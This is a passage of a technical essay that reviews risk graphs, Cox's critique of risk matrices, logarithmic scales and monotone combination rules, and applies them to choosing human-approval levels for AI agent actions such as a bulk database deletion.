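In *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)*, Baybutt identifies this kind of double credit as one of several faults in the standard process-industry graph. The graph's avoidance parameter depends on how skilled the supervision is, how fast the event develops, how easily people recognize the danger, whether they can escape, and the safety experience with similar processes. A good safety record could therefore both improve the avoidance rating and lead the team to choose a lower demand rate.

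Baybutt also objects to parameters with only two values. The avoidance options in the standard graph are "possible under certain conditions" and "almost impossible", and people tend to see such definitions as the two ends of a range. When a case falls in the middle, they have to choose a value that is too cautious or too optimistic, and they are more likely to disagree with each other.

The objection about weak discrimination is more fundamental. SILs differ by factors of ten, so the parameters should separate risks that differ by factors of ten or more. Exposure and avoidance typically range only from 0.1 to 1. The frequency of the initiating failure and the reliability of existing safeguards vary far more, but the graph combines both in the demand rate, which has three values. Frequent pump seal failures behind two good safeguards can end up in the same column as a rare failure with no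 safeguard.

Baybutt's revised graph separates these factors:

| Parameter | Levels | What the levels represent |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating cause (I) | 6 | From once in 100,000 years to once a year, in steps of ten |
| Enabling conditions (E) | 2 | A tenfold reduction in risk, or none |
| Safeguards (S) | 3 | A hundredfold reduction, a tenfold reduction, or none |
| Consequence (C) | 5 | From no adverse impact to multiple deaths |

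The team looks up the frequency of the initiating cause in a table instead of estimating it. The table assigns a level to each type of failure, such as I5 for a pump seal failure, which means once in ten years. Ideally, companies would fill in this table from their own failure records.

In one of Baybutt's examples, a stuck relief valve releases toxic gas once in 100 years (level I4). Operators are present less than 10% of the time, which reduces the risk tenfold, and a gas alarm with a human response reduces it tenfold again, to once in 10,000 years. Because several people could die, the graph requires SIL 1. In the other example, an operator puts the wrong catalyst into a reactor about once a year. People are always present, but an automatic quench system reduces the risk by a factor of 100, to once in 100 years. The possible consequence is the same, and the graph requires SIL 3. The remaining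 risk is 100 times greater than in the gas example, so the requirement is correctly two SILs higher.

The revised graph clearly handles orders of magnitude better. Baybutt also says it gives more consistent results, but supports this with the two worked examples rather than a trial in which several teams rate the same scenarios. The lookup table could make teams agree even if its frequencies were wrong for their plant.

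### Whether tools and people agree

In *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery*, Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012) applied 31 tools to the same 20 hazardous situations. Two teams rated each situation independently and then settled their differences, so the remaining variation came mainly from the tools. The researchers converted every result to a percentage of the tool's highest risk level. The tools' averages across the 20 situations ranged from 37.5% to 91.7%. Sixteen of the situations received the lowest possible level from at least one tool and the highest from at least one other.

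Two tools from the same ISO document on machine risk assessment fall at the top and near the bottom of that range. The higher one adds scores into a class, as IEC 62061 does, and averaged 91.7%. The lower one is a risk graph with two ratings each for severity, exposure and avoidance and three for probability, and it averaged 50.8%. The conversion to percentages gives higher averages to tools with fewer levels. A tool that used all its levels equally often would average 67% with three levels, like the class method, and 58% with six, like the graph, which accounts for about 9 of the 41 points between them. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the class method gives exposure too much weight relative to the probability of the event. In the risk graph, 15 of the 24 combinations of ratings lead to one of the two lowest levels.

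Some of the risk graph's results are hard to defend. It gave its highest level to the risk of recurrent light burns for a worker who cuts hot panels five hours a day. It gave its second-lowest level to the risk for a worker who changes a lathe tool twice a shift in the path of a robot that could start unexpectedly and kill them. The graph's severity scale also ranks losing a fingertip the same as death, because both are irreversible.

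The 31 tools did not include the ISO 13849-1 graph. The closest was a matrix from an American robot safety standard, which has the same three two-valued inputs. The matrix averaged 84%. Gauthier and colleagues think it rates risks so high because it omits the probability of a hazardous event, so it cannot lower a rating when controls are reliable. The basic ISO 13849-1 graph also omits this probability.

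In *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery*, Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues (2018) tested whether people agree on risk ratings by asking 25 safety advisors, maintenance and safety staff, and engineers to rate four situations on six severity scales and five probability scales. On average, 83% of participants chose the most common severity level, but only 49% chose the most common probability level. The probability scales had more levels on average, which makes agreement less likely, but the gap remained among scales with four levels, where agreement was between 70% and 89% for severity and 47% for probability. Better wording may not help much, since a probability scale with no known flaws reached only 46% agreement.

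A two-level severity scale, as in the ISO approach, works well for obvious cases but poorly for those in the middle. Overall agreement on such a scale was 90%, and all 25 participants agreed on three of the four situations. They split 60 to 40 on the fourth, in which an automated vehicle could cause bruises or a simple fracture. Because severity has a weight of 2 on the ISO 13849-1 graph, the same split there would put ten of the 25 people at a PLr two levels below the others, even with identical ratings for exposure and avoidance.

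*Machine Safety*, a summary of the wider project from Quebec's occupational safety research institute (IRSST), adds that a tool can amplify disagreement about a parameter by giving it more influence than the rest. By this standard, ISO 13849-1 is right to give the most weight to severity, the parameter people agree on most, but a third severity level would make it more robust. For AI actions, the finding is another reason to take the probability of error from past records where they exist.

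### From safety functions to human reviewers

Users of the IEC 61508 graph must rate the demand as if the planned safety function did not exist. Applying this rule to the oversight of AI actions would prevent the circularity in Quadri's score.

The three conditions for choosing P_A also apply to a wrong deletion. The loss is avoidable if something alerts the company that records are missing, the company can restore them by a route the agent cannot damage, and the alert comes before the backup expires. "Backup: yes" satisfies none of these conditions. The output "b" corresponds to cases where the right response is to change the action rather than add another approval. For example, the agent could mark the 40,000 records as inactive, and the actual deletion could wait a month.

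Risk graphs are also good for screening, and de Salis defends them mainly for this use. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, teams use a redesigned graph to gather what operators and engineers know about a hazard, and specialists then calculate the SIL. Team members say whether the initiating event happens about every 1, 3, 10 or 30 years, or choose "U" for unknown or never experienced. "U" leads to the lowest requirement. In a refinery with decades of records, an event that nobody has seen is probably rare. A company that started using an agent last month would have seen very few kinds of error, so the same rule would be dangerous for its agent.

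Machine and plant designers have time to consider each rating. Participants in Gauthier and colleagues' 2018 study needed about three hours to make and comment on 44 ratings, or roughly four minutes each. An agent makes hundreds of calls in a session, so software has to supply most of the ratings. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a guideline from Norway's offshore industry that uses field data to set a minimum SIL for common safety functions, and keeps risk graphs and other methods for the rest. A company could likewise set a minimum oversight level for each common type of action in advance, so that software would only need to check the facts that vary at run time, such as the date of the last successful restore.

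Exposure, which in the safety standards measures how much time people spend near a hazard, does not transfer well to AI actions. How often the agent deletes things makes no difference to the risk of a single deletion, and a rule that raised the oversight level with frequency would send the most common actions to a person. Exposure could instead mean how many records the action reaches. The deletion would then be F2, and the result would be d with a working backup and e without one, but the number of records would count twice, in severity and in exposure.

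The outputs are even less transferable. A SIL or PLr specifies how reliable a piece of equipment must be, and engineers can select and test parts until the equipment meets that requirement, whereas an oversight level specifies only what a person does. Comparing the two requires the reviewer's catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. The risk reduction factor is 1 / (1 − catch rate), so a reviewer who stops 80% of dangerous actions provides a factor of only 5. Stopping 90% provides a factor of 10, the lower edge of SIL 1, and reaching SIL 2 requires stopping 99%.

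Process engineers are cautious about relying on people. Foord and colleagues allow a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an operator who responds to an alarm, provided that the alarm is independent of the control system and the operator has enough time and can do something effective. In Baybutt's catalyst example, the operators get no credit because they would have to act immediately. Approval beforehand avoids the time problem because the agent waits, but the reviewer may not be able to tell which of the 40,000 customers are still active.

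Foord and colleagues describe a safety function that fails on average once in 50 years and protects against two hazards, one that arises every two weeks and one that arises every ten years. It achieves only SIL 1 for the frequent hazard but SIL 3 for the rare one, because the fortnightly demands keep testing it and reveal any failure quickly. Frequent requests make a human reviewer less reliable, however, because of approval fatigue.

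How cautious a graph should be depends partly on whether extra caution weakens other checks. Torres-Echeverria reports that risk graphs tend to require higher SILs than more detailed methods, and that raising a safety function by one level can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A plant can spend that money without making its other safety functions less reliable. But if a company rounds every uncertain action up to level 2, its reviewers have less attention for everything else, and its other checks get worse.

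## What is wrong with risk matrices

A risk matrix assigns a category of risk from only two ratings. Its rows are bands of likelihood, its columns are bands of severity, and the color of each cell, usually green, yellow or red, shows the category. People use matrices in fields as different as terrorism analysis and highway construction (Cox, 2008, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*), and weather services use them to choose warnings (Taggart and Wilke, 2025, *Warnings based on risk matrices*). If a company writes oversight levels into the cells instead of colors, the matrix becomes a combination rule that anyone can read. But Cox showed that matrices have mathematical faults, and some of them remain no matter how carefully the bands are defined.

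In most of this criticism, risk means expected loss. Suppose one column covers losses of $1,000 to $10,000, the next covers $10,000 to $100,000, and a row covers likelihoods of 1% to 10%. A 9% chance of losing $9,000 has an expected loss of $810. A 1.1% chance of losing $11,000 has an expected loss of $121, but it falls in the column for larger losses. If its cell has a more serious color, the matrix ranks the $121 risk above the $810 risk, which is called a ranking reversal.

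This can happen even when every risk is rated correctly. The cell for smaller losses covers expected losses from $10 to $1,000, and its neighbor covers those from $100 to $10,000. Any two risks in the overlap, between $100 and $1,000, can end up in the wrong order.

### Cox's three conditions

Cox proposed three conditions that a matrix should meet even if it cannot rank every risk correctly. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post, explains them and the proofs that follow from them:

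- Weak consistency means that every risk in a red cell is higher than every risk in a green cell. Yellow cells may overlap with both.
- Betweenness means that a small rise in likelihood and severity cannot take a risk straight from green to red. Any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one has to cross a cell of another color.
- Consistent coloring means that equal risks should have the same color. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only at the extremes. A cell is red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in a green cell. Green cells follow the mirror-image rule, and the remaining cells get an intermediate color.

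These conditions restrict the colors because the edges of the cells cannot follow the lines of equal risk. A higher severity needs a lower likelihood to give the same expected loss, so each line slopes downward from left to right, while the edges are horizontal or vertical.

Cox's first lemma is that a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. If two such cells did, the line of equal risk through the middle of the edge would have part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below, so some green risks would be higher than some red ones. The same argument applies to any two neighboring cells of different colors, which is why the $810 reversal is possible.

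The second lemma is that no red cell can be in the left column or the bottom row if both scales start at zero. The line for a sufficiently small risk then runs through every cell in that column and row, including the green bottom-left cell. A red cell there would therefore contain some risks smaller than some of those in the green cell.

It follows that a matrix needs at least three colors, because something has to separate red from green. With all three conditions, the whole left column and bottom row must be green, and the second column and second row cannot contain any red. Only one three-color scheme is then possible for a matrix with three rows and columns, and only one for a matrix with four. This is the four-by-four version, with severity as a percentage of the worst loss on the scale:

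| Likelihood | Severity 0–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 50–75% | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 25–50% | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–25% | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, adds that five rows and columns allow two schemes.

Even the permitted scheme can give a higher rating to a risk with a lower expected loss. A 24% chance of the worst loss is green, although its expected loss is 24% of the maximum. A 26% chance of losing 26% of the maximum is yellow, although its expected loss is less than 7% of the maximum. The conditions rule out such reversals between red and green, but not those that involve yellow.

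One defense is that these conditions require more than such a coarse tool is meant to provide. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends matrices for comparing issues within one system or activity, but warns that they are not effective for understanding absolute risk. Julian Talbot (2018), who defends matrices as a practitioner, notes that Cox asks people to use them "with caution" and does not call for their abolition. This defense works fairly well against the objection about consistent coloring, but not against the one about weak consistency, because a matrix that rates some risks green and some smaller risks red isn't reliable even for rough screening.

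### Logarithmic scales

Changing the scales is a better answer. In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) proposes logarithmic axes, on which each band is a fixed multiple of the one before. These better distinguish hazards that span several orders of magnitude. They also make the lines of equal risk straight diagonals, so the sum of a cell's row and column numbers indicates the order of magnitude of its risk.

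With tenfold bands, the highest risk in a cell is 100 times the lowest. Cells whose sums differ by one still overlap, but cells whose sums differ by two or more do not, so a single yellow diagonal between green and red is enough for weak consistency. Reversals between neighboring cells also become uncommon. In the dollar example, if likelihood and severity are independent and evenly distributed on logarithmic scales within each cell, a random pair of risks, one from each cell, has a 1 in 24 chance of being in the wrong order.

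The second lemma also doesn't apply to logarithmic scales if their lowest bands stop above zero, so a red cell may appear in the bottom row. But many matrices label their lowest band "under 1%", which includes chances of one in a billion, so the lemma still applies to them.

Careful design can prevent reversals between risk categories that are far enough apart, but no choice of colors can prevent every reversal between neighboring categories, because they always share an edge somewhere. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, is therefore only partly right that designers can avoid reversals by understanding the risk model behind a matrix and carefully matching severity and likelihood levels to risk categories.

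### Poor resolution and negative correlation

Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The share depends on which hazards the pairs are drawn from. Eight to Late gives an example in which likelihood and severity are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The permitted three-by-three scheme has five green cells and one red, so a random pair contains one green hazard and one red with a probability of 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or 12%. For the four-by-four scheme, the probability is 22%. Only these pairs are certain to be ranked correctly by color. Both percentages are higher than Cox's figure for typical matrices, but the great majority of comparisons are still uncertain or tied.

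Risk matrices produce ties because they give very different risks the same rating, a problem called range compression. How much this matters depends on how the matrix is used. Someone who has money to fix ten out of 50 hazards needs to know which are worst, and a matrix that gives 20 of them the same color doesn't show that.

Negative correlation between likelihood and severity is a more serious problem, because it can make a matrix rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox considered a two-by-two matrix that rates a hazard "low" if its likelihood and severity are both low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" otherwise. In his example, likelihood = z − severity, so more severe hazards are always less likely. If z = 0.75 and both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, a hazard with severity 0.1 has a likelihood of 0.65 and a risk (likelihood × severity) of 0.065, and the matrix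 rates it "medium". A hazard with 0.375 on both scales has a risk of 0.141, more than twice as high, but the matrix rates it "low".

This happens for every such pair on the line. The product is highest in the middle, where both ratings are low, and every "medium" hazard lies nearer the ends, where the product is smaller. So every comparison between the two categories is wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" here. If severity and likelihood rose together, the matrix would put every hazard in "low" or "high", and those two categories would be in the correct order.

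Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the problem on real hazards, which don't lie exactly on a line. They studied twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian frequency data from 1987 to 1996 and judging the severities themselves, in powers of ten. The correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81, strong enough to expect the problem. The green category did show range compression, with risks from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000. But both infections in the next category had higher risks than any in green, so the categories were in the right order.

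Vatanpour and colleagues found reversals only after they generated four extra hazards from an equation fitted to the data. Two of these were in the medium category with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was in the lower, green category. They conclude that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical scope in their data. Their conclusion is reasonable, although the test was small, with twelve infections in only two categories. The scales were also logarithmic, unlike those in Cox's example, so the result partly supports Levine's remedy.

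### Multiplying ordinal ratings

Many matrices score each cell by multiplying its two ratings. The product of two ordinal ratings has no defined meaning, unlike the product of a probability and a loss in dollars, which is an amount in dollars. Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but multiplying 3 by 2 seems plausible once numbers replace the words.

As with averages, renumbering the grades can reverse the ranking of two hazards. A scale that starts at 0 is worse still, because any hazard with the lowest likelihood then scores 0, even a catastrophic one.

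The practice is common nonetheless. Wolters Kluwer criticizes guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority whose numbers imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* uses a matrix because its data are ordinal ratings from 1 to 5, but then describes multiplying such ratings to get a risk score.

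Weighting likelihood and consequence does not help. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, describes a US Army matrix that supposedly multiplies likelihood by 0.4 and consequence by 0.6, then multiplies the results together. This would multiply every score by 0.24 and leave the order unchanged. The printed scores instead match a weighted sum, in which the weights can change the order, but Wall finds no justification for the weights used.

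Adding ratings can be valid if the scales are logarithmic, as the demand rate scale is in the IEC 61508 graph. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, adds the ranks from logarithmic scales for severity, exposure and controllability. Krisper considers the standard's thresholds arbitrary. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the addition, which is sound to the extent that each step on every scale multiplies the risk by the same factor.

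### Matrices in the oil industry

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, looked for these faults in published papers. They searched the Society of Petroleum Engineers' database and found 407 papers from 2000 or later that mentioned risk matrices. Of these, 68 recommended matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one, and removing repeated examples left 30. All 30 violated at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, a risk in a yellow cell could have a higher expected loss than risks in red cells. For example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million was yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million, while a 45% chance of losing $25 million was red, with an expected loss of $11.25 million.

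Their main example is a published assessment of what could go wrong if a well loses fluid during drilling. Both axes have six bands. Most companies number the bands upward, so that 6 is worst and a high product means high risk. Others number them downward, so that 1 is worst and a low product means high risk. Five of the 30 papers did this. The expected losses in this table use a single assumed loss for each outcome:

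| Outcome | Chance | Assumed loss (million dollars) | Expected loss (million dollars) | Upward score and rank | Downward score and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | 3 | 1.2 | 20, first | 6, second |
| Well-control problem | 10% | 12.5 | 1.25 | 15, second | 8, third |
| Blowout | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 12, third | 5, first |

The blowout has the highest expected loss, but it ranks last or first depending on the direction of the numbering. Neither numbering ranks the risks by expected loss.

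The choice of band limits affects the ranking just as much. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest probability band at 1% or less and made each further limit n times the previous one. With upward scores and n = 2.15, the well-control problem ranks first. With n = 2.25, which is no more or less correct, severe fluid losses rank first and the blowout last. The larger n raises one limit from 9.9% to 11.4% and another to just above 5%, so the well-control problem, with a 10% chance, and the blowout, with a 5% chance, each fall into a lower band.

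Range compression is most extreme in the top band, which covers all losses above 20 million dollars, so a loss of 20 million gets the same score as one of 50 billion, roughly what the 2010 Macondo blowout cost BP. Thomas and colleagues also measure distortion with a "lie factor", the relative change in the real value divided by the relative change in the score. One paper's probability axis had an average lie factor of 5,935. This measure exaggerates the distortion in logarithmic scales, where a small change in score is meant to represent a large change in value, but it does show why readers shouldn't treat the scores as proportions.

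The sample shows how engineers who recommend matrices design them, but not how often those matrices led to bad decisions. Thomas and colleagues know of no published study in which matrices improved risk decisions, but they themselves only found design faults and did not compare teams with and without a matrix.

Talbot defends matrices by arguing that they promote robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, practitioners made a similar argument when Bratvold presented the findings, and Bratvold answered that with matrices "we are having the wrong conversation". Thomas and colleagues concede that any method that gets people to discuss risks is helpful. But they found that "frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another, so two people who agree on the word may still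 disagree by a factor of ten. The value of discussion is a good reason to use a matrix in a workshop, but it doesn't justify having software consult a matrix hundreds of times in a session when nobody discusses the result.

### A table of oversight levels

A company could design a table for its agent with tenfold bands and the illustrative cut-offs of 10, 500 and 20,000 dollars of expected loss. In this version, each cell has the level that fits the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale:

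| Chance of error | Loss of 100–1,000 dollars | 1,000–10,000 | 10,000–100,000 | 100,000–1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1–10% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1–1% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01–0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The database deletion, with a 2% chance of losing 50,000 dollars, gets level 2, the same level it gets under the multiplication rule when there is no working backup.

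Several of the faults matter less when choosing an oversight level. Using the table doesn't require multiplying ordinal ratings, so the direction of the numbering is irrelevant. Poor resolution is mostly harmless because two actions that both wait for approval don't need to be ranked, but it becomes a problem when reviewers can't keep up and someone has to choose which actions to check first. Range compression at the top also matters less if level 3 already applies, since no stricter level exists.

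The table still puts some pairs of actions in the wrong order. The 9% chance of losing 9,000 dollars gets level 1, although its expected loss of 810 dollars should put it at level 2. The 1.1% chance of losing 11,000 dollars gets level 2, although its expected loss of 121 dollars should put it at level 1. As a result, the first action runs without the approval it should have waited for, and a reviewer spends time on the second, which could have run without approval. These errors are limited, however, because every level 2 action in this table has a higher expected loss than every level 0 action, and no action is more than one level away from the result of the multiplication rule. A designer can check any table for these two properties, and this check is probably the most useful part of Cox's work for oversight.

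Range compression also matters wherever a cell contains one of the cut-offs. Expected losses in the deletion's cell run from 100 to 10,000 dollars, on both sides of the 500 dollar cut-off. If actions are evenly distributed across the cell on logarithmic scales, about a quarter of them would need only level 1. Finer bands or a direct calculation would avoid those approvals when the inputs are good enough, but often the inputs are not. If the 2% comes from one error in 50 checked selections, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, which overlaps all four rows. Krisper notes that assigning a value to a single band discards this uncertainty.

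Whether negative correlation is a problem depends on the company's actions. Vatanpour and colleagues expect it to be common, because organizations work hardest to make severe events rare. A company that tests its payment tools thoroughly and its note-taking tools hardly at all would see this pattern. The correlation could also be positive, perhaps for large payments. Vatanpour and colleagues advise looking at the data where they exist. For an agent, the company can compare the table's levels with the losses in its logs.

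A company may want to break Cox's condition for the bottom row. If the lowest likelihood band reaches down to zero, Cox's theorem requires every cell in that row to be green, even the one for the worst possible loss. An agent could then delete the entire customer database with only a log entry if someone rated an error "very unlikely". A company can reasonably require approval for such an action at any likelihood, because estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable and because it may care more about a ruinous loss than the expected value suggests. Wall argues that risk has no meaning without the decision maker's preferences, and that the colors must reflect them. The drawback of requiring approval at any likelihood is that people will have to review some actions with a tiny expected loss.

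A risk matrix, like any rule that rates one action at a time, misses losses that accumulate. Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A matrix from the US military standard MIL-STD-882C arguably gives both the highest frequency rating and ranks the ten-pound spill higher because each spill is worse, even though the small spills total 52.5 pounds a week. An agent's small changes can add up in the same way, and no choice of cell levels fixes this. They need a limit on the total, such as the budget in *Bounded Agents*.

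Cox's objection that risk categories cannot determine how to allocate resources for reducing risk applies fully here, because the categories omit what resources each measure requires and how much it helps. Under the table, the deletion goes to a reviewer. The table has no axis for the backup, so nothing in it would lead anyone to test the backup instead. Adding that axis with three grades would raise the number of cells from 16 to 48.

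## Monotone rules for combining signals

Under a monotone rule, the oversight level never falls when one or more risk signals rise and none falls. This prevents a dangerous action from getting less oversight than a milder one, an error that someone filling in a 48-cell table cell by cell can easily make and that is hard to spot at a glance. The condition requires no probabilities or weights, so a designer can apply it to a formula, a risk graph or a table that a committee wrote by hand.

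### The partial order

Suppose an action has the ratings s = (s₁, …, sₙ), arranged so that a higher rating always means more danger. (Reversibility therefore has to enter as irreversibility.) Another action t is at least as dangerous on every signal if sᵢ ≤ tᵢ for each i, or s ≤ t for short. A rule f is monotone if

f(s) ≤ f(t) whenever s ≤ t.

Decision analysts call the relation between s and t "dominance". Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, uses it as a basic constraint on sorting, so that an option that is better on all criteria cannot go into a worse category.

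The order is partial because it leaves some pairs unranked. A 5% chance of losing 50,000 dollars is worse than a 2% chance of losing the same amount. But a 1% chance of losing 100,000 dollars and a 10% chance of losing 1,000 are incomparable, since each is worse on one signal. A monotone rule may rank either one higher or give both the same level. CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same point in *Decision Points are Ordered Sets* about SSVC, the scheme it developed for deciding how urgently to fix software vulnerabilities. It adds that the values need a direction but no numerical scale, so "none, few, many" works as well as a set of intervals.

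### Checking a table

To check that a table is monotone, a designer only has to compare neighboring cells, which differ by one grade on one signal. Any more dangerous combination can be reached one grade at a time, so if the oversight level never falls on a single step, it never falls over several. The 48-cell table has 1,128 pairs of cells, of which 552 are comparable, but only the 104 pairs of neighbors need checking. The four-by-four table of oversight levels has 24 pairs of neighbors, and in each pair the more dangerous cell has at least as high a level as the other.

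Monotonicity also makes it easy to check whether an unknown signal matters. The company can work out the oversight level twice, using the signal's lowest and highest possible values. If both give the same level, so does every value in between, and the company doesn't need to find out more. If the levels differ, as they do for the database deletion under several of the rules below, the missing information is worth some effort to get.

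### How much the condition settles

Two signals with three grades each have nine combinations. If a table assigns one of four oversight levels to each combination, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible tables, of which 980 (0.4%) are monotone.

The number 980 comes from a problem that Percy MacMahon studied around 1900. A plane partition, as Krattenthaler (2015), in *Plane Partitions in the Work of Richard Stanley and His School*, explains, is a grid of whole numbers that never increase along a row or down a column. Replacing each number with a stack of that many cubes gives a pile that slopes away from one corner. A monotone table with levels 0 to 3, rotated by 180 degrees, is exactly such a pile in a 3 by 3 by 3 box. For a box with sides a, b and c, MacMahon's formula gives the number of piles as the product of

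(i + j + k − 1) / (i + j + k − 2)

over all i from 1 to a, j from 1 to b and k from 1 to c. An online encyclopedia of integer sequences lists the results for cubes, including the 980, in OEIS's *A008793*.

Monotonicity removes the absurd tables but still leaves 980 to choose from. Even if the designer requires level 0 for the safest combination and level 3 for the most dangerous one, 650 remain. Under one of them, every action runs freely except in the worst combination, and under another, every action goes to a person except in the safest. The four-by-four table is one of 24,696 monotone tables of its size.

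The number of possible rules grows rapidly with the number of signals. For yes/no signals and only two outcomes, Ersek Uyanık counts 168 monotone rules with four signals and more than 2.4 trillion with seven. These rules differ in how they trade one signal off against another, so the designer has to choose among them on grounds other than monotonicity.

### How common rules treat the deletion

These illustrative grades cover three signals:

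| Grade | Chance of error | Loss before recovery | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 0.1% | Under 1,000 dollars | Tested undo |
| 1 | 0.1–1% | 1,000–10,000 | Tested undo that restores only part |
| 2 | 1–10% | 10,000–100,000 | Untested undo |
| 3 | Over 10% | Over 100,000 | No undo |

The deletion has the grades (2, 2, 2), and a successful trial restore would change them to (2, 2, 0). For comparison, an agent that files support tickets picks the wrong folder 20% of the time. Each mistake costs 5 dollars and is easy to reverse, so filing a ticket has the grades (3, 0, 0). Another agent proposes an irreversible supplier payment of 500,000 dollars with a 0.05% chance of error, which has the grades (0, 3, 3).

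| Rule | Deletion, untested backup | Deletion, after trial restore | Ticket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the grades | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of the grades, cut-offs 4, 6 and 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected loss, cut-offs 10, 500 and 20,000 dollars | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum, with level 3 for any loss over 100,000 dollars | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The expected loss is calculated on the assumption that the backup will fail if untested and has a 95% chance of working after the trial restore. All four rules are monotone, but between them they assign the payment three different levels of oversight.

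Under the **maximum**, a low signal can never offset a high one. The rule needs only ordinal grades, but a 2 on one signal has to call for as much oversight as a 2 on any other. It needlessly requires a person to file the tickets, and testing the backup doesn't reduce the required oversight because the other two grades are still 2. The maximum suits signals that would each justify the required oversight alone.

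A **weighted sum** lets signals offset each other at a fixed rate. In the table above, the weights are equal, so one grade less on any signal cancels one grade more on another. The ISO 13849-1 graph is also a weighted sum, with a double weight for severity. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) ties weighted averages to interval scales, on which differences are meaningful. All the signals must also share the same scale. The grades for error and loss come close to meeting these conditions because most of their steps are tenfold. The irreversibility grades do not, because if an untested backup works half the time, going from an untested undo to no undo only doubles the risk.

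**Multiplication** allows the most offsetting, since a factor near zero can cancel any loss. It needs ratio scales, which have a true zero. Marichal reports a theorem by Aczél and colleagues that gives some support for multiplying. If the signals and the result are all on ratio scales and the signals' units are independent, the rule must be a product of functions of the individual signals. But the product depends heavily on the smallest estimate. The payment's expected loss is 250 dollars at a 0.05% chance of error, but at 0.1% it would be 500 dollars and the payment would need approval. A company that has made a few hundred such payments cannot tell these two error rates apart.

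A **veto** sets a limit on one signal that the others cannot offset. Below the limit, the rule still adds the signals on the same scale, but the veto itself needs only a cut-off. The combined rule is still monotone because it takes the higher of two monotone results. A company could also set a limit in the other direction and let every action with a possible loss under 10 dollars run freely. If it uses both kinds of limit, it must decide which takes priority when they conflict, for example when an agent tries to send an email that nobody can recall but that could cost at most 5 dollars.

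A **table written by experts** can allow offsetting in some rows and forbid it in others, and it needs only ordered grades. But the experts have to fill it in, and three signals with four grades each need 64 rows. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* suggests that a table with four outcomes may be too big once it has 60 rows, because analysts then gather details that rarely change the result. Using three grades per signal would reduce the table to 27 rows, and monotonicity reduces the work further. For example, if the experts give the middle combination level 2, seven other rows must have at least level 2 and another seven at most level 2.

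The experts should judge concrete cases. Ersek Uyanık argues against asking people how important each criterion is, because a weight means different things in different models. A database administrator can probably say whether a particular deletion should wait for approval, but would find it much harder to say whether reversibility deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.4. That number is also of little use without knowing the formula it goes into.

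### ELECTRE TRI and majority-rule sorting

Decision analysts have developed methods for ordered categories that avoid adding up unlike ratings. ELECTRE TRI, which dates from 1992, compares each option with a set of limits, one for each criterion. Majority-rule sorting (MR-Sort) is a simpler version. For oversight, it could allow an action to run without prior approval if

Σ wᵢ ≥ λ, summed over the signals with sᵢ < bᵢ.

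Here bᵢ is the limit for signal i, wᵢ is the signal's weight, and λ is the majority required.

Suppose the three signals have equal weights of 1/3, λ is 2/3, and the limits are a 5% chance of error, a loss of 10,000 dollars and an untested undo. With the backup untested, only the deletion's chance of error is within its limit, so the deletion waits. After a trial restore, two signals are within their limits, and the deletion can go ahead with a review afterward. Each signal is compared only with its own limit, so the signals need no common scale, which helps when one is in dollars and another is a label.

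However, the method ignores how far a signal is past its limit. A loss of 900,000 dollars counts the same as one of 50,000. ELECTRE TRI therefore includes vetoes, so the action has to wait if any signal is bad enough, regardless of the majority. It also softens the limits, so that a signal just past its limit still counts in part. These additions make the method harder to set up. By Ersek Uyanık's parameter count, ELECTRE TRI would require 22 numbers for three signals and four levels, compared with 13 for MR-Sort without vetoes.

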